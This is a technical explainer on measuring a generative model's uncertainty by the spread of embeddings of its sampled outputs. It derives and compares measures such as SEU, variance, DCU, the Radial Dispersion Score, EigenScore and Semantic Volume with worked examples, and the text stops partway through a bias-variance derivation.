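# Measuring a generative model's uncertainty by the spread of its sampled outputs

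## What does uncertainty mean when many outputs would be acceptable?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new data, such as text, images, speech or molecular structures. Large language models, which write text, are the best-known kind. Running a model twice on the same input usually gives two different outputs, because the model makes some of its choices at random. Several outputs drawn this way for one input are its *sampled outputs*. There is some reason to trust them if they are all much the same in substance, and some reason not to if they vary widely. Researchers measure this spread by converting each output into a vector and calculating how far apart the vectors are. The method's main appeal is that it requires no answer key. But outputs can also differ without any of them being bad, so the spread must be interpreted with care.

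The randomness is easiest to see in text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe the step: the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure can then pick one according to those probabilities. *Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides the model's raw score $z_i$ for each token by the temperature $T$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

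$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A measure of spread means little unless the sampling temperature is also reported. If a model has only two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the top token is always chosen, so the sampled outputs should all be identical, however little the model knows. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, sampled at temperature 1 and turned off the usual truncation of unlikely tokens so that the outputs would reflect the model's own distribution.

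### Why a classifier's confidence score does not carry over

A classifier gives a probability to each label in a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". The probability of the top label serves as a confidence score. Another measure is entropy, which describes how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. Both measures work because the labels are few and mutually exclusive.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token sequences, and many of them share a meaning, so the probability of a single answer is spread over all its wordings. *Wat zei je?* (Xiao, Gomez and Gal, 2020), a paper on machine translation, points out that even an approximate entropy over such a space is prohibitive to compute. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) gives a small-scale example by removing the answer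 choices from multiple-choice questions about recordings. The free-form responses then have to be grouped by meaning before its sampling-based measures can count how many agree.

The probability of the one sentence the model produced is easier to get, but it is the product of the token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, so a long sentence looks doubtful merely because it is long. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens corrects this. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this average correlated with human ratings of translations at between 0.21 and 0.65, depending on the language pair. It can also fail badly. In one of their examples, two translations from Estonian had almost equal average log-probabilities, -0.50 and -0.48, but human raters gave the first 62 points out of 100 and the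 second 1.

Many models provide no usable probability. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, observe that many generative models learn only how to produce samples, and that the companies behind closed language models often withhold the probabilities. Outside text, a likelihood may be a weak guide even when it is available. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two scores on 10,000 generated molecules. The likelihood-based score had a rank correlation of -0.15 with the stability of the molecule, and a score based on measured variability had a correlation of -0.28. A perfect score would have a correlation of -1, so even the stronger of the two is modest.

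### Three things that "no unique ground truth" can mean

Sometimes an output has only one correct meaning but can be worded in many ways. Fomicheva and colleagues sampled several translations of one Estonian sentence, all of them good. Some had a "split" between internal and external viewpoints, and another had a "gap". The choice between those two words has no bearing on whether to trust the translation, so a useful measure should not depend on it.

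A question can also have several correct answers that differ in meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A well-informed model will divide its probability among camels, scorpions and foxes, so its sampled outputs will differ in meaning even though all are correct. The study tested sixteen uncertainty methods on five language models, using matched versions of the same questions, some with one valid answer and some with several. On average across the models, all sixteen methods were worse at telling good answers from bad when several answers were valid.

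Some tasks, such as writing the next sentence of a short story, have no correct output, only better and worse ones. Sui gave 28 language models the openings of professionally written stories and compared the author's next sentence with the model's own. Sui measured uncertainty by how improbable a text is under the model. The human sentences scored roughly two to four times as high as the models' sentences, and higher uncertainty went with higher writing quality, with diminishing returns at the extremes. This measure differs from the spread of several samples, so the result does not settle how spread would behave, but it does make it unsafe to assume that less uncertain output is better in fiction.

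### Embeddings

A measure that ignores wording has to compare outputs by their content. An *encoder* is a separate model that turns an output into an *embedding*: a vector, often of several hundred numbers, placed so that outputs alike in content lie close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

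Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (-4, 3) it is 0. *Embedding spread* is any measure of how far apart the embeddings of the sampled outputs for one input are. The formulas differ mainly in how they combine the pairwise comparisons.

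The approach can be applied to images and sound as well as text, because encoders exist for all three. Gruber and Buettner argue that uncertainty methods built for language do not transfer to image generation. Their own method needs only samples and a way to compare them, and they apply it to images, synthetic speech and answers to questions.

How well this works depends on which of the three situations applies. An encoder that places paraphrases close together mostly solves the problem of varied wording. It doesn't help with the desert animals, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things and a good encoder should keep them apart. For the story, the distance between two continuations shows that they differ, but not which is better.

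### Predictive, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Predictive uncertainty* is the total variability of a model's output for an input. Gruber and Buettner call it an informal concept that people expect to relate to the model's error even when the right answer is unavailable. Researchers commonly divide it in two. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has failed to learn, and better training could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* would remain even for a perfect model, because the input allows several outputs. A model that answers the desert question with "camel", "scorpion" and "fox" has aleatoric uncertainty. One that answers "camel", "penguin" and "trout" also has epistemic uncertainty. Both give three different answers, so someone who knows only that the answers differ cannot distinguish the two cases.

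Researchers dispute both definitions. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a learner with two remaining hypotheses: an event is either certain to happen or certain not to. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that a coin toss is no longer pure chance for anyone who knows the full physical state of the coin. Their example from language models is a request for a post announcing a research job. A short request yields posts of every length and tone, while one that specifies length, audience and tone yields a narrower range. The model could not reduce the variation given the short prompt, but the user could easily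 do so by adding detail. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful as long as one states what is being held fixed, such as the prompt.

### How to judge an uncertainty score

A good uncertainty score ranks bad outputs above good ones, but its values need not mean anything on their own. Researchers can compute the score without a *reference output*, one that people have accepted as good. To test the score, though, they usually need one to compare with each generated output, which they then mark right or wrong. For free text, another language model often does the marking (GPT-5 in *Why Don't You Know?*, a much smaller model in the audio study), and its mistakes affect the test results.

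The most common summary is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Take four outputs, each the answer to a different question:

| Output | Verdict | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.6 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 |
| D | right | 0.1 |

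There are four ways to pair a wrong output with a right one. A scores above both B and D, and C scores above D but below B. Three pairs out of four are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

AUROC gives little information about any particular cut-off. In the example above, discarding the two most uncertain outputs, A and B, leaves C and D, and half of the outputs are still right. Discarding three leaves only D, which is right. The best method can therefore depend on the test. ICLR Blogposts report a finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that the best method for detecting wrong outputs was not the best for deciding when to abstain. Where quality comes in degrees, a correlation replaces AUROC. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty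 Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) uses AUROC for right-or-wrong losses and the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, for graded ones.

### Earlier work in meteorology and translation

Weather forecasters used the spread of repeated runs decades before anyone applied it to language models. In a chaotic atmosphere, small errors in the starting conditions grow at a rate that depends on the day's weather, so some forecasts deserve more trust than others. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, recalls that in November 1985 the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, began to base monthly forecasts on seven runs started from conditions twelve hours apart. Two years later the meteorologist Henk Tennekes declared that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill". Roulston (2005)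 reports that several such ensembles had shown a link between spread and error. But Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between the two, and that spread is most informative when it is unusually large or small. The AMS Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* entry explains that this is because spread estimates the expected error, not the error in a single case. A forecast from a widely scattered ensemble can still be right by luck, and so can one sampled output from a generative model. The spread of real ensembles also tends to be too small, which Palmer describes as a persistent problem in the field.

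In 2020, two groups developed similar measures for machine translation. Both used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so each translation came from a slightly different version of the model. Fomicheva and colleagues produced 30 translations per sentence and averaged the similarity of their wording over all pairs. The correlation with professional translators' ratings ranged from 0.17 for English to German, where nearly all the translations were good and so there was little difference to predict, to 0.67 for Romanian to English. For Nepali to English it was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the stronger of two systems trained on rated translations. Xiao and colleagues defined the distance between two translations as one minus BLEU, a score of word overlap between 0 and 1, and called the average squared distance BLEU variance. When they gave Dutch sentences to a model trained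 on German, the average BLEU variance was at least 4,772 in every band of sentence length, on a scale where 10,000 is total disagreement, while for German sentences it never exceeded 2,795. On familiar news text, with a large training set, the model's own probability score did slightly better than BLEU variance. Both groups' measures compare wording, so two translations that mean the same thing but share few words count as a disagreement.

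## How is the spread of sampled outputs measured?

The two translation studies of 2020 compared sampled outputs by their wording. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) compares their embeddings instead. In one example, one answer to a question about mitochondria says they produce "energy for the cells", and another says they provide energy "to cells in the body". An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, did not judge the answers equivalent, but the cosine similarity of their embeddings was 0.974. Grewal and colleagues attribute the entailment model's result to the extra words "in the body".

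Most measures of embedding spread follow the same steps:

1. Run the model $N$ times on one input and keep the $N$ sampled outputs.
2. Pass each output through the encoder to get its embedding.
3. Divide each embedding by its own length. The results, $u_1, \dots, u_N$, all have length 1.
4. Average them to get the mean vector, $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i$.
5. Compute one number from the $u_i$ and $m$.

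After the third step, only the direction of an embedding matters, and the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity. The mean $m$ has length 1 if all the embeddings point the same way, but it is usually shorter. The more their directions differ, the more the embeddings cancel out and the shorter $m$ becomes.

### Variance and average cosine

The variance of the embeddings is their average squared distance from the mean:

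$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|u_i - m\|^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives $\|u_i\|^2 - 2\,u_i \cdot m + \|m\|^2$. The first term is always 1. Because the $u_i$ average to $m$, the middle term averages to $-2\|m\|^2$. That leaves

$$V = 1 - \|m\|^2$$

So $V$ is 0 when all the outputs share one direction and 1 when they cancel completely.

Grewal and colleagues use a different formula, which they call Semantic Embedding Uncertainty (SEU). It is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of different outputs:

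$$\mathrm{SEU} = 1 - \bar{c}, \qquad \bar{c} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

The two formulas are closely related. The squared length of $m$ is the sum of all $N^2$ dot products between embeddings, divided by $N^2$. In $N$ of those products an embedding meets itself, which gives 1. The other $N(N-1)$ average $\bar{c}$. Therefore

$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar{c}$$

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives $V = \frac{N-1}{N}(1-\bar{c})$, or

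$$\mathrm{SEU} = \frac{N}{N-1}\,V$$

The factor appears because $V$ counts the comparison of each output with itself, which is always a perfect match, and SEU leaves it out.

Suppose a model answers a question five times. Four answers are identical, and the fifth has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. Of the ten pairs, six have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of 0.5. The average is 0.8, so SEU is 0.2 and $V$ is 0.16. If the fifth answer is less related to the others, with a cosine of 0, the average falls to 0.6, SEU rises to 0.4 and $V$ rises to 0.32.

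SEU is also half the average squared distance between two outputs, because $1 - u \cdot v = \frac{1}{2}\|u - v\|^2$ for vectors of length 1. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) uses this identity for the written reasoning of language models. It keeps identical texts in the average if the model produced them separately. This is the right choice for measuring uncertainty, because removing duplicates would discard how often the model gave each answer. In the example, only two answers would remain, and SEU would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 even though the model gave the same answer four times out of five.

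### Fitting a distribution gives the same ranking

Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, take what looks like a different route. They treat the embeddings as random draws from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which plays roughly the role of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It has a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ all directions are equally likely, and as $\kappa$ grows the draws crowd around $\mu$. The density at a point $u$ is

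$$p(u) = C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot u}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. Directional Concentration Uncertainty (DCU) is $1/\kappa$ for the distribution that fits the sampled outputs best.

The best fit is the one with the highest likelihood. Adding up the logarithm of the density over the $N$ embeddings gives

$$N \log C_d(\kappa) + \kappa\, \mu \cdot \sum_i u_i$$

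For any $\kappa$ above 0, this is largest when $\mu$ points in the direction of $m$. The second term is then $N\kappa\|m\|$, so the embeddings now affect the fit only through the length of $m$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\kappa$ to zero leaves one equation:

$$A_d(\kappa) = \|m\|$$

$A_d$, a ratio of two Bessel functions, rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $\kappa$ grows. Each length of $m$ between 0 and 1 therefore corresponds to exactly one $\kappa$, and a shorter $m$ gives a smaller $\kappa$ and a higher DCU.

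SEU, $V$ and DCU therefore rank inputs in the same order whenever $N$ and the encoder are fixed, though on different scales. In three dimensions, where $A_d(\kappa)$ is $\coth \kappa - 1/\kappa$, the two sets of five answers above have DCUs of 0.083 and 0.175. In 1,024 dimensions, the values are about 0.00017 and 0.00038, so the second set is still the more uncertain one.

Other papers use measures based on $\|m\|$ under different names. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the "circular variance" $1 - \|m\|$, but averages over the layers of a single model instead of over sampled outputs. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines a measure of how similar the texts in a collection are, which equals $\|m\|^2$, or $1 - V$.

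AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so SEU, $V$ and DCU must have identical AUROCs on the same outputs and embeddings. If two papers report different results for them, the difference must come from something other than the formula. Grewal and colleagues sampled five outputs at temperature 0.5 and embedded them with Sentence-BERT, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues sampled ten and embedded them with e5-large-v2. Both groups scored answers by their word overlap with the reference output, but the pass mark was 0.3 in the first study and 0.1 in the second.

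The equivalence no longer holds if $N$ varies between inputs. For example, if one input has two sampled outputs with a cosine of 0.5 and another has ten with an average pairwise cosine of 0.6, the first has the higher SEU (0.5 versus 0.4) but the lower $V$ (0.25 versus 0.36). DCU ranks the two inputs in the same order as $V$ because both measures depend only on $m$. SEU is the better choice when $N$ varies, since its expected value does not depend on $N$. It estimates 1 minus the average similarity of two independent outputs, which equals 1 plus the model's kernel entropy if cosine is the kernel.

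An estimate that is right on average can still be inaccurate for a single input. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and a second answer 20% of the time, and the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The true value of SEU is then 0.16. With five samples, there is a 33% chance that all the answers agree and the measured spread is 0. With ten samples, the chance is 11%. Changing the formula cannot fix this, because the second answer is missing from the sample.

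### The scale depends on the encoder

An SEU of 0.2 has no fixed meaning. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports the average cosine between random pairs of comments from one collection, under three models:

| Model that produced the embeddings | Average cosine of random pairs | Corresponding SEU |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.480 |
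| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.889 |

An SEU of 0.2 would be more than twice the typical gap between two unrelated comments under DeBERTa, but less than a quarter of the typical gap under mpnet. The cut-off above which to distrust an output therefore has to be set separately for each encoder. Some of the difference arises because nearly all DeBERTa embeddings share a common direction, which raises every cosine similarity regardless of what the texts say. Longer comments lie closer to that direction, so length also affects the similarity.

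### The Radial Dispersion Score

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, propose a measure that can rank inputs differently from $V$. Their Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) adds up the distances from the mean without squaring them:

$$\mathrm{RDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|u_i - m\|_1$$

The subscript 1 stands for the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. It is the distance a taxi drives on a square street grid, whereas the Euclidean distance is the straight line. RDS thus makes two changes to $V$, which have different effects.

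Using plain distances instead of squared ones gives a lone outlier less weight. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, each of the four identical answers lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from the mean, and the odd one lies at 0.8. The odd answer supplies 80% of the total squared distance but only half of the total plain distance, which is 1.6. A second set of five answers, in which every pair has a cosine of 0.85, has a lower SEU (0.15 against 0.2) but a higher total Euclidean distance (1.73 against 1.6). SEU therefore ranks the set with one outlier as more uncertain, while total Euclidean distance ranks the generally looser set as more uncertain. Which should worry a user more is open to debate. Nguyen and colleagues justify the $\ell_1$ distance partly by saying that it responds more strongly to large deviations, but plain distances respond less strongly to them than $V$ does.

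The $\ell_1$ distance is harder to defend, because it depends on the coordinate axes. If the common answer is at (1, 0) and the odd one is at (0.5, 0.87), their cosine is 0.5 and RDS is 2.19. Rotating both answers 30 degrees clockwise moves them to (0.87, -0.5) and (0.87, 0.5). Their cosine is still 0.5 and $V$ is still 0.16, but RDS drops to 1.6. In the 384 dimensions of the encoder that Nguyen and colleagues used, rotation alone could move the score anywhere between 1.6 and about 31. An encoder trained to produce the right cosines could just as well have produced the rotated embeddings, so the part of the score that changes with rotation carries no information about the outputs.

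The effect is probably small in practice. For a randomly chosen direction in 384 dimensions, the $\ell_1$ length is about 15.6 times the Euclidean length, and the ratio varies by only one or two percent, so RDS would mostly reorder inputs that were nearly tied. The effect could be larger if a few coordinates dominate the embeddings. The Euclidean version avoids the problem, and Nguyen and colleagues include it in their tests for reference.

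#### Weighting by probability

When the model's token probabilities are available, Nguyen and colleagues give each output a weight $p_i$, its share of the total likelihood of the sampled outputs. The weights enter twice, in the mean and in the sum:

$$\mathrm{RDS}_w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, \|u_i - m_w\|_1, \qquad m_w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, u_i$$

They estimate the likelihood from the average log-probability per token. The aim is to stop improbable and possibly meaningless outputs from inflating the score.

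One objection to weighting samples by probability is that random sampling already gives probable answers more influence on the mean, because they turn up more often. If the model gives a one-token answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, five samples might contain them four times and once. The rarer answer then makes up 20% of the sample, which matches its probability. After weighting, its share falls to $0.2/(4 \times 0.8 + 0.2)$, or about 6%. If the two answers' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, weighting reduces the average Euclidean distance to the mean from 0.32 to 0.11. The weighted score therefore makes the model look more certain than it is. It may still rank inputs well, but it no longer estimates the spread of the model's outputs.

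#### Scoring a single output

SEU, $V$, DCU and RDS each give an input a single score, which is the same for every answer the model might return. The distance of one output's embedding from the mean can serve as a score for that output alone. In the five-answer example, the common answer has a Euclidean distance of 0.2 and the odd one 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues sample ten answers and choose the one with the lowest single-output score.

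Choosing the output whose unit-length embedding $u_i$ has the smallest Euclidean distance to the mean embedding $m$ amounts to a soft majority vote. The squared distance is $1 - 2\,u_i \cdot m + \|m\|^2$, and only the middle term differs between outputs of the same input, so the method selects the output with the highest average cosine to the others. Unlike counting identical answers, this works even when no two answers are worded the same, but it will not select a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

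### Does variance saturate when answers oppose each other?

When the outputs form tight groups on opposite sides of the sphere, the mean shrinks towards zero and $V$ approaches its maximum of 1. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that $V$ then no longer distinguishes between uncertain inputs, while RDS keeps growing with the disagreement.

The simplest test is two equally large groups of identical answers, separated by an angle $\theta$. Every answer is then at a Euclidean distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$ from the mean, and $V$ is the square of that:

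| Angle between the groups | $V$ | Average Euclidean distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 150° | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both measures level off, and the plain distance does so earlier. Between 120 and 180 degrees, $V$ rises by a third and the distance by about 15%. Using the $\ell_1$ distance multiplies the last column by a constant that depends on how the line between the groups lies relative to the axes, so the shape of the curve stays the same. The claim is therefore wrong for two opposed groups.

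When the mean embedding is exactly zero, $V$ cannot distinguish two opposed groups of answers from answers scattered evenly in all directions, because it equals 1 for both. The Euclidean form of RDS cannot distinguish them either, because every embedding is at distance 1 from the mean and the total is always $N$. The $\ell_1$ form does give different totals, but only because the embeddings lie differently relative to the axes. *Distance Is All You Need* shows that RDS is at least $\sqrt{N}$ in this case while $V$ is 1, but this compares a sum over $N$ outputs with an average. Dividing RDS by $N$ would not change any ranking.

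The case is also unlikely to arise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mean of zero requires an average cosine of $-1/(N-1)$, or -0.11 for ten outputs. None of the three models in the table of random comments comes close. Ten outputs as unrelated as those comments would have a $V$ of 0.80 under mpnet, 0.43 under BGE and 0.07 under DeBERTa. Answers to one question share a topic, so they should usually be closer together than that. Even when two answers contradict each other, their embeddings need not point in opposite directions. Saturation is therefore a poor explanation for why RDS had a slightly higher average AUROC than $V$ when Nguyen and colleagues tested them.

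### EigenScore and Semantic Volume

Another family of measures is based on how many independent directions the outputs spread in. The dot products of all pairs of embeddings form an $N \times N$ table called the Gram matrix. Its $N$ eigenvalues describe how far the embeddings extend along $N$ perpendicular directions. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, and their product is the determinant. If all the outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are zero, so the determinant is zero.

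Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore, which is based on such a table. They use no separate encoder. Their vectors are internal states of the language model itself, taken from a middle layer at the last token of each output, so the method needs access to the model's internals. The formula is

$$\mathrm{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{N}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \lambda_i$$

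where $\Sigma$ is the table, $\alpha = 0.001$ is a small number added along its diagonal to keep the determinant above zero, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after that addition. They sampled ten outputs at temperature 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly describe EigenScore as the trace of the covariance matrix, which equals the average squared distance from the mean. The original paper uses the logarithm of the determinant, as does *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025). LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty measures, also averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*). The measure that Nguyen and colleagues call "EigenEmbed", and present as EigenScore computed with an external encoder, is $V$. Their argument about saturation therefore applies to $V$ and not to EigenScore.

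The trace of $\Sigma$ could not replace the original, because it would be the same whether the outputs agreed or not. Chen and colleagues call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, but they subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates instead of the mean of the outputs, $m$. The trace therefore adds up the squared lengths of the resulting vectors. If they had subtracted $m$ from vectors of length 1, the trace would have been $N$ times $V$.

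Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, apply the same idea to embeddings from an external encoder, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathrm{Semantic\ Volume} = \log\det(U^\top U + \varepsilon I), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-10}$$

The columns of $U$ are the embeddings, and the determinant of $U^\top U$ is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are those embeddings. The box is thin if two embeddings are at a small angle, and has no volume if they are identical. Li and colleagues sample 20 outputs at temperature 1. Before computing the determinant, they use principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to 20, which improved their results. They also apply the measure to paraphrases of a question to detect whether the question is ambiguous. They choose the cut-off for the score using 100 labelled examples.

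#### What near-duplicates do to a determinant

A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, so it reacts mainly to the smallest ones, which correspond to directions in which the outputs barely differ. The table below gives the measures for four sets of five answers. RDS is in its Euclidean form, and logarithms are natural. The last two columns show the log-determinant of the Gram matrix for two values of $\varepsilon$. The smaller is from Semantic Volume, and the larger equals the $\alpha$ of EigenScore.

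| Five answers | SEU | $V$ | RDS | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical, one at cosine 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.60 | -68.0 | -19.6 |
| Four identical, one at cosine 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2.26 | -67.7 | -19.3 |
| All pairs at cosine 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.73 | -6.1 | -6.1 |
| All pairs at cosine 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.14 | -26.0 | -23.2 |

The last row could represent five versions of one sentence with trivial differences in wording. Its SEU and RDS scores indicate almost perfect certainty. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, its log-determinant is -26.0, which indicates much more uncertainty than the -67.7 for four identical answers and one unrelated answer. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, the order is reversed.

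The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects the measurement when some outputs are identical, although Li and colleagues say that it only keeps the computation stable because it is negligible beside the largest eigenvalue. The logarithm depends most on the smallest eigenvalues. Every exact duplicate adds an eigenvalue of zero, and $\varepsilon$ alone then determines its contribution, which is -23.0 at $10^{-10}$ and -6.9 at $10^{-3}$. Reducing the dimensions beforehand does not help, since identical embeddings remain identical. The problem should be worst for short factual answers, which a model often repeats word for word, while long answers sampled at temperature 1 are rarely exact copies.

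The determinant is also a poor measure of spread when embeddings point in opposite directions. For two embeddings of length 1 separated by an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, which is largest when they are at right angles. It falls to zero when they are opposite because the box they span is then as flat as it is for identical embeddings. This matters less in practice because embeddings of real answers seldom have strongly negative cosines.

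Both groups justify using the logarithm of the determinant by linking it to entropy. For a multivariate bell curve with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the differential entropy (the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities) is $\frac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma$ plus a constant. The link is loose because embeddings that fall into a few separate clusters do not form a bell curve. Ten outputs can also spread in at most nine directions around their mean, so in a space of hundreds of dimensions their estimated covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. The result is finite only because a constant is added before taking the logarithm.

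*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) treats the embeddings as a mixture of several groups, each with its own meaning, rather than a single bell curve. The determinant then grows as the groups move apart, which a measure of uncertainty should do. But the total covariance also includes the variation within each group, so more varied phrasing of a single meaning raises the determinant too, as the last row of the table shows.

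### One name, several formulas

Readers can't tell exactly what a paper computed from the name of its measure. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a general log-determinant formula and notes that some versions use a table of cosines and others a Gram matrix. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tests an "RDS" and a "Semantic Volume". Its RDS is the average Euclidean distance from the mean, which does not depend on the axes. Its Semantic Volume subtracts the mean from the embeddings first and sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$. Subtracting the mean changes the geometry considerably. For example, the embeddings of four identical answers and one different answer then lie on a single line through the origin, and the only nonzero eigenvalue equals $N$ times $V$.

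*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses the volume of a hull rather than a determinant of this kind. It finds a small number of extreme points, or archetypes, that enclose the embeddings. Its Geometric Volume is the logarithm of the volume of the hull around those points, divided by the number of dimensions the hull occupies. The hull depends on where its corners are, not on how many outputs are at each one. If five outputs contain two different answers at a cosine of 0.5, the hull is the line between them whether the answers split four to one or three to two, but SEU is 0.2 for the first split and 0.3 for the second.

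## Why should the spread predict how good an output is?

SEU, $V$ and the related measures use nothing but the model's own outputs, so they have no built-in connection to quality. To find one, compare a sampled output with a reference output. For a single input, let $u$ be the embedding of a random output of the model, and let $y$ be the embedding of an independent random choice from all the acceptable outputs. The model's embeddings have mean $m_P$ and variance $V_P$, and the acceptable ones have mean $m_Q$ and variance $V_Q$. Then

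$$E\|u-y\|^2 = V_P + V_Q + \|m_P - m_Q\|^2$$

We can prove this by writing $u - y$ as $(u - m_P) + (m_P - m_Q) - (y - m_Q)$ and squaring it. The three squares give the three terms on the right. The cross terms average to zero because $u - m_P$ and $y - m_Q$ are independent and each averages to zero.

The left side is the model's expected error, if distance from a reference output is a fair measure of error. Samples from the model can be used to estimate $V_P$, but not the other terms. $V_Q$ depends on how many different outputs people would accept. The last term, the squared bias, depends on how far the model's average output is from the average acceptable one.

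The spread therefore ranks two inputs correctly unless the sum of the other two terms, $V_Q$ and the squared bias, differs in the opposite direction by more than $V_P$ does. It would be sufficient, but isn't necessary, for their sum to be the same for every input. Over a large set of inputs, the spread correlates positively with expected error if a straight line fitted to their sum as a function of $V_P$ has a slope above -1.

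### Mistakes have to disagree with each other

Suppose a question has one right answer, so $V_Q$ is zero, and the model gives either that answer or one particular wrong answer. The embeddings of the two answers have a cosine of 0.5, so their squared distance is 1. If the wrong answer has probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the squared bias is $p^2$, for a total of $p$.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Variance $V_P$ | Squared bias | Expected error |
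|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The spread rises with the error up to $p = 0.5$ and then falls, so a model that is right 80% of the time has the same spread as one that is right 20% of the time.

The outlook improves if there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose there are $k$ equally likely wrong answers, and every two different answers have a cosine of 0.5. The expected error is still $p$, but the variance is now

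$$V_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (1-p)^2 - \frac{p^2}{k}\right)$$

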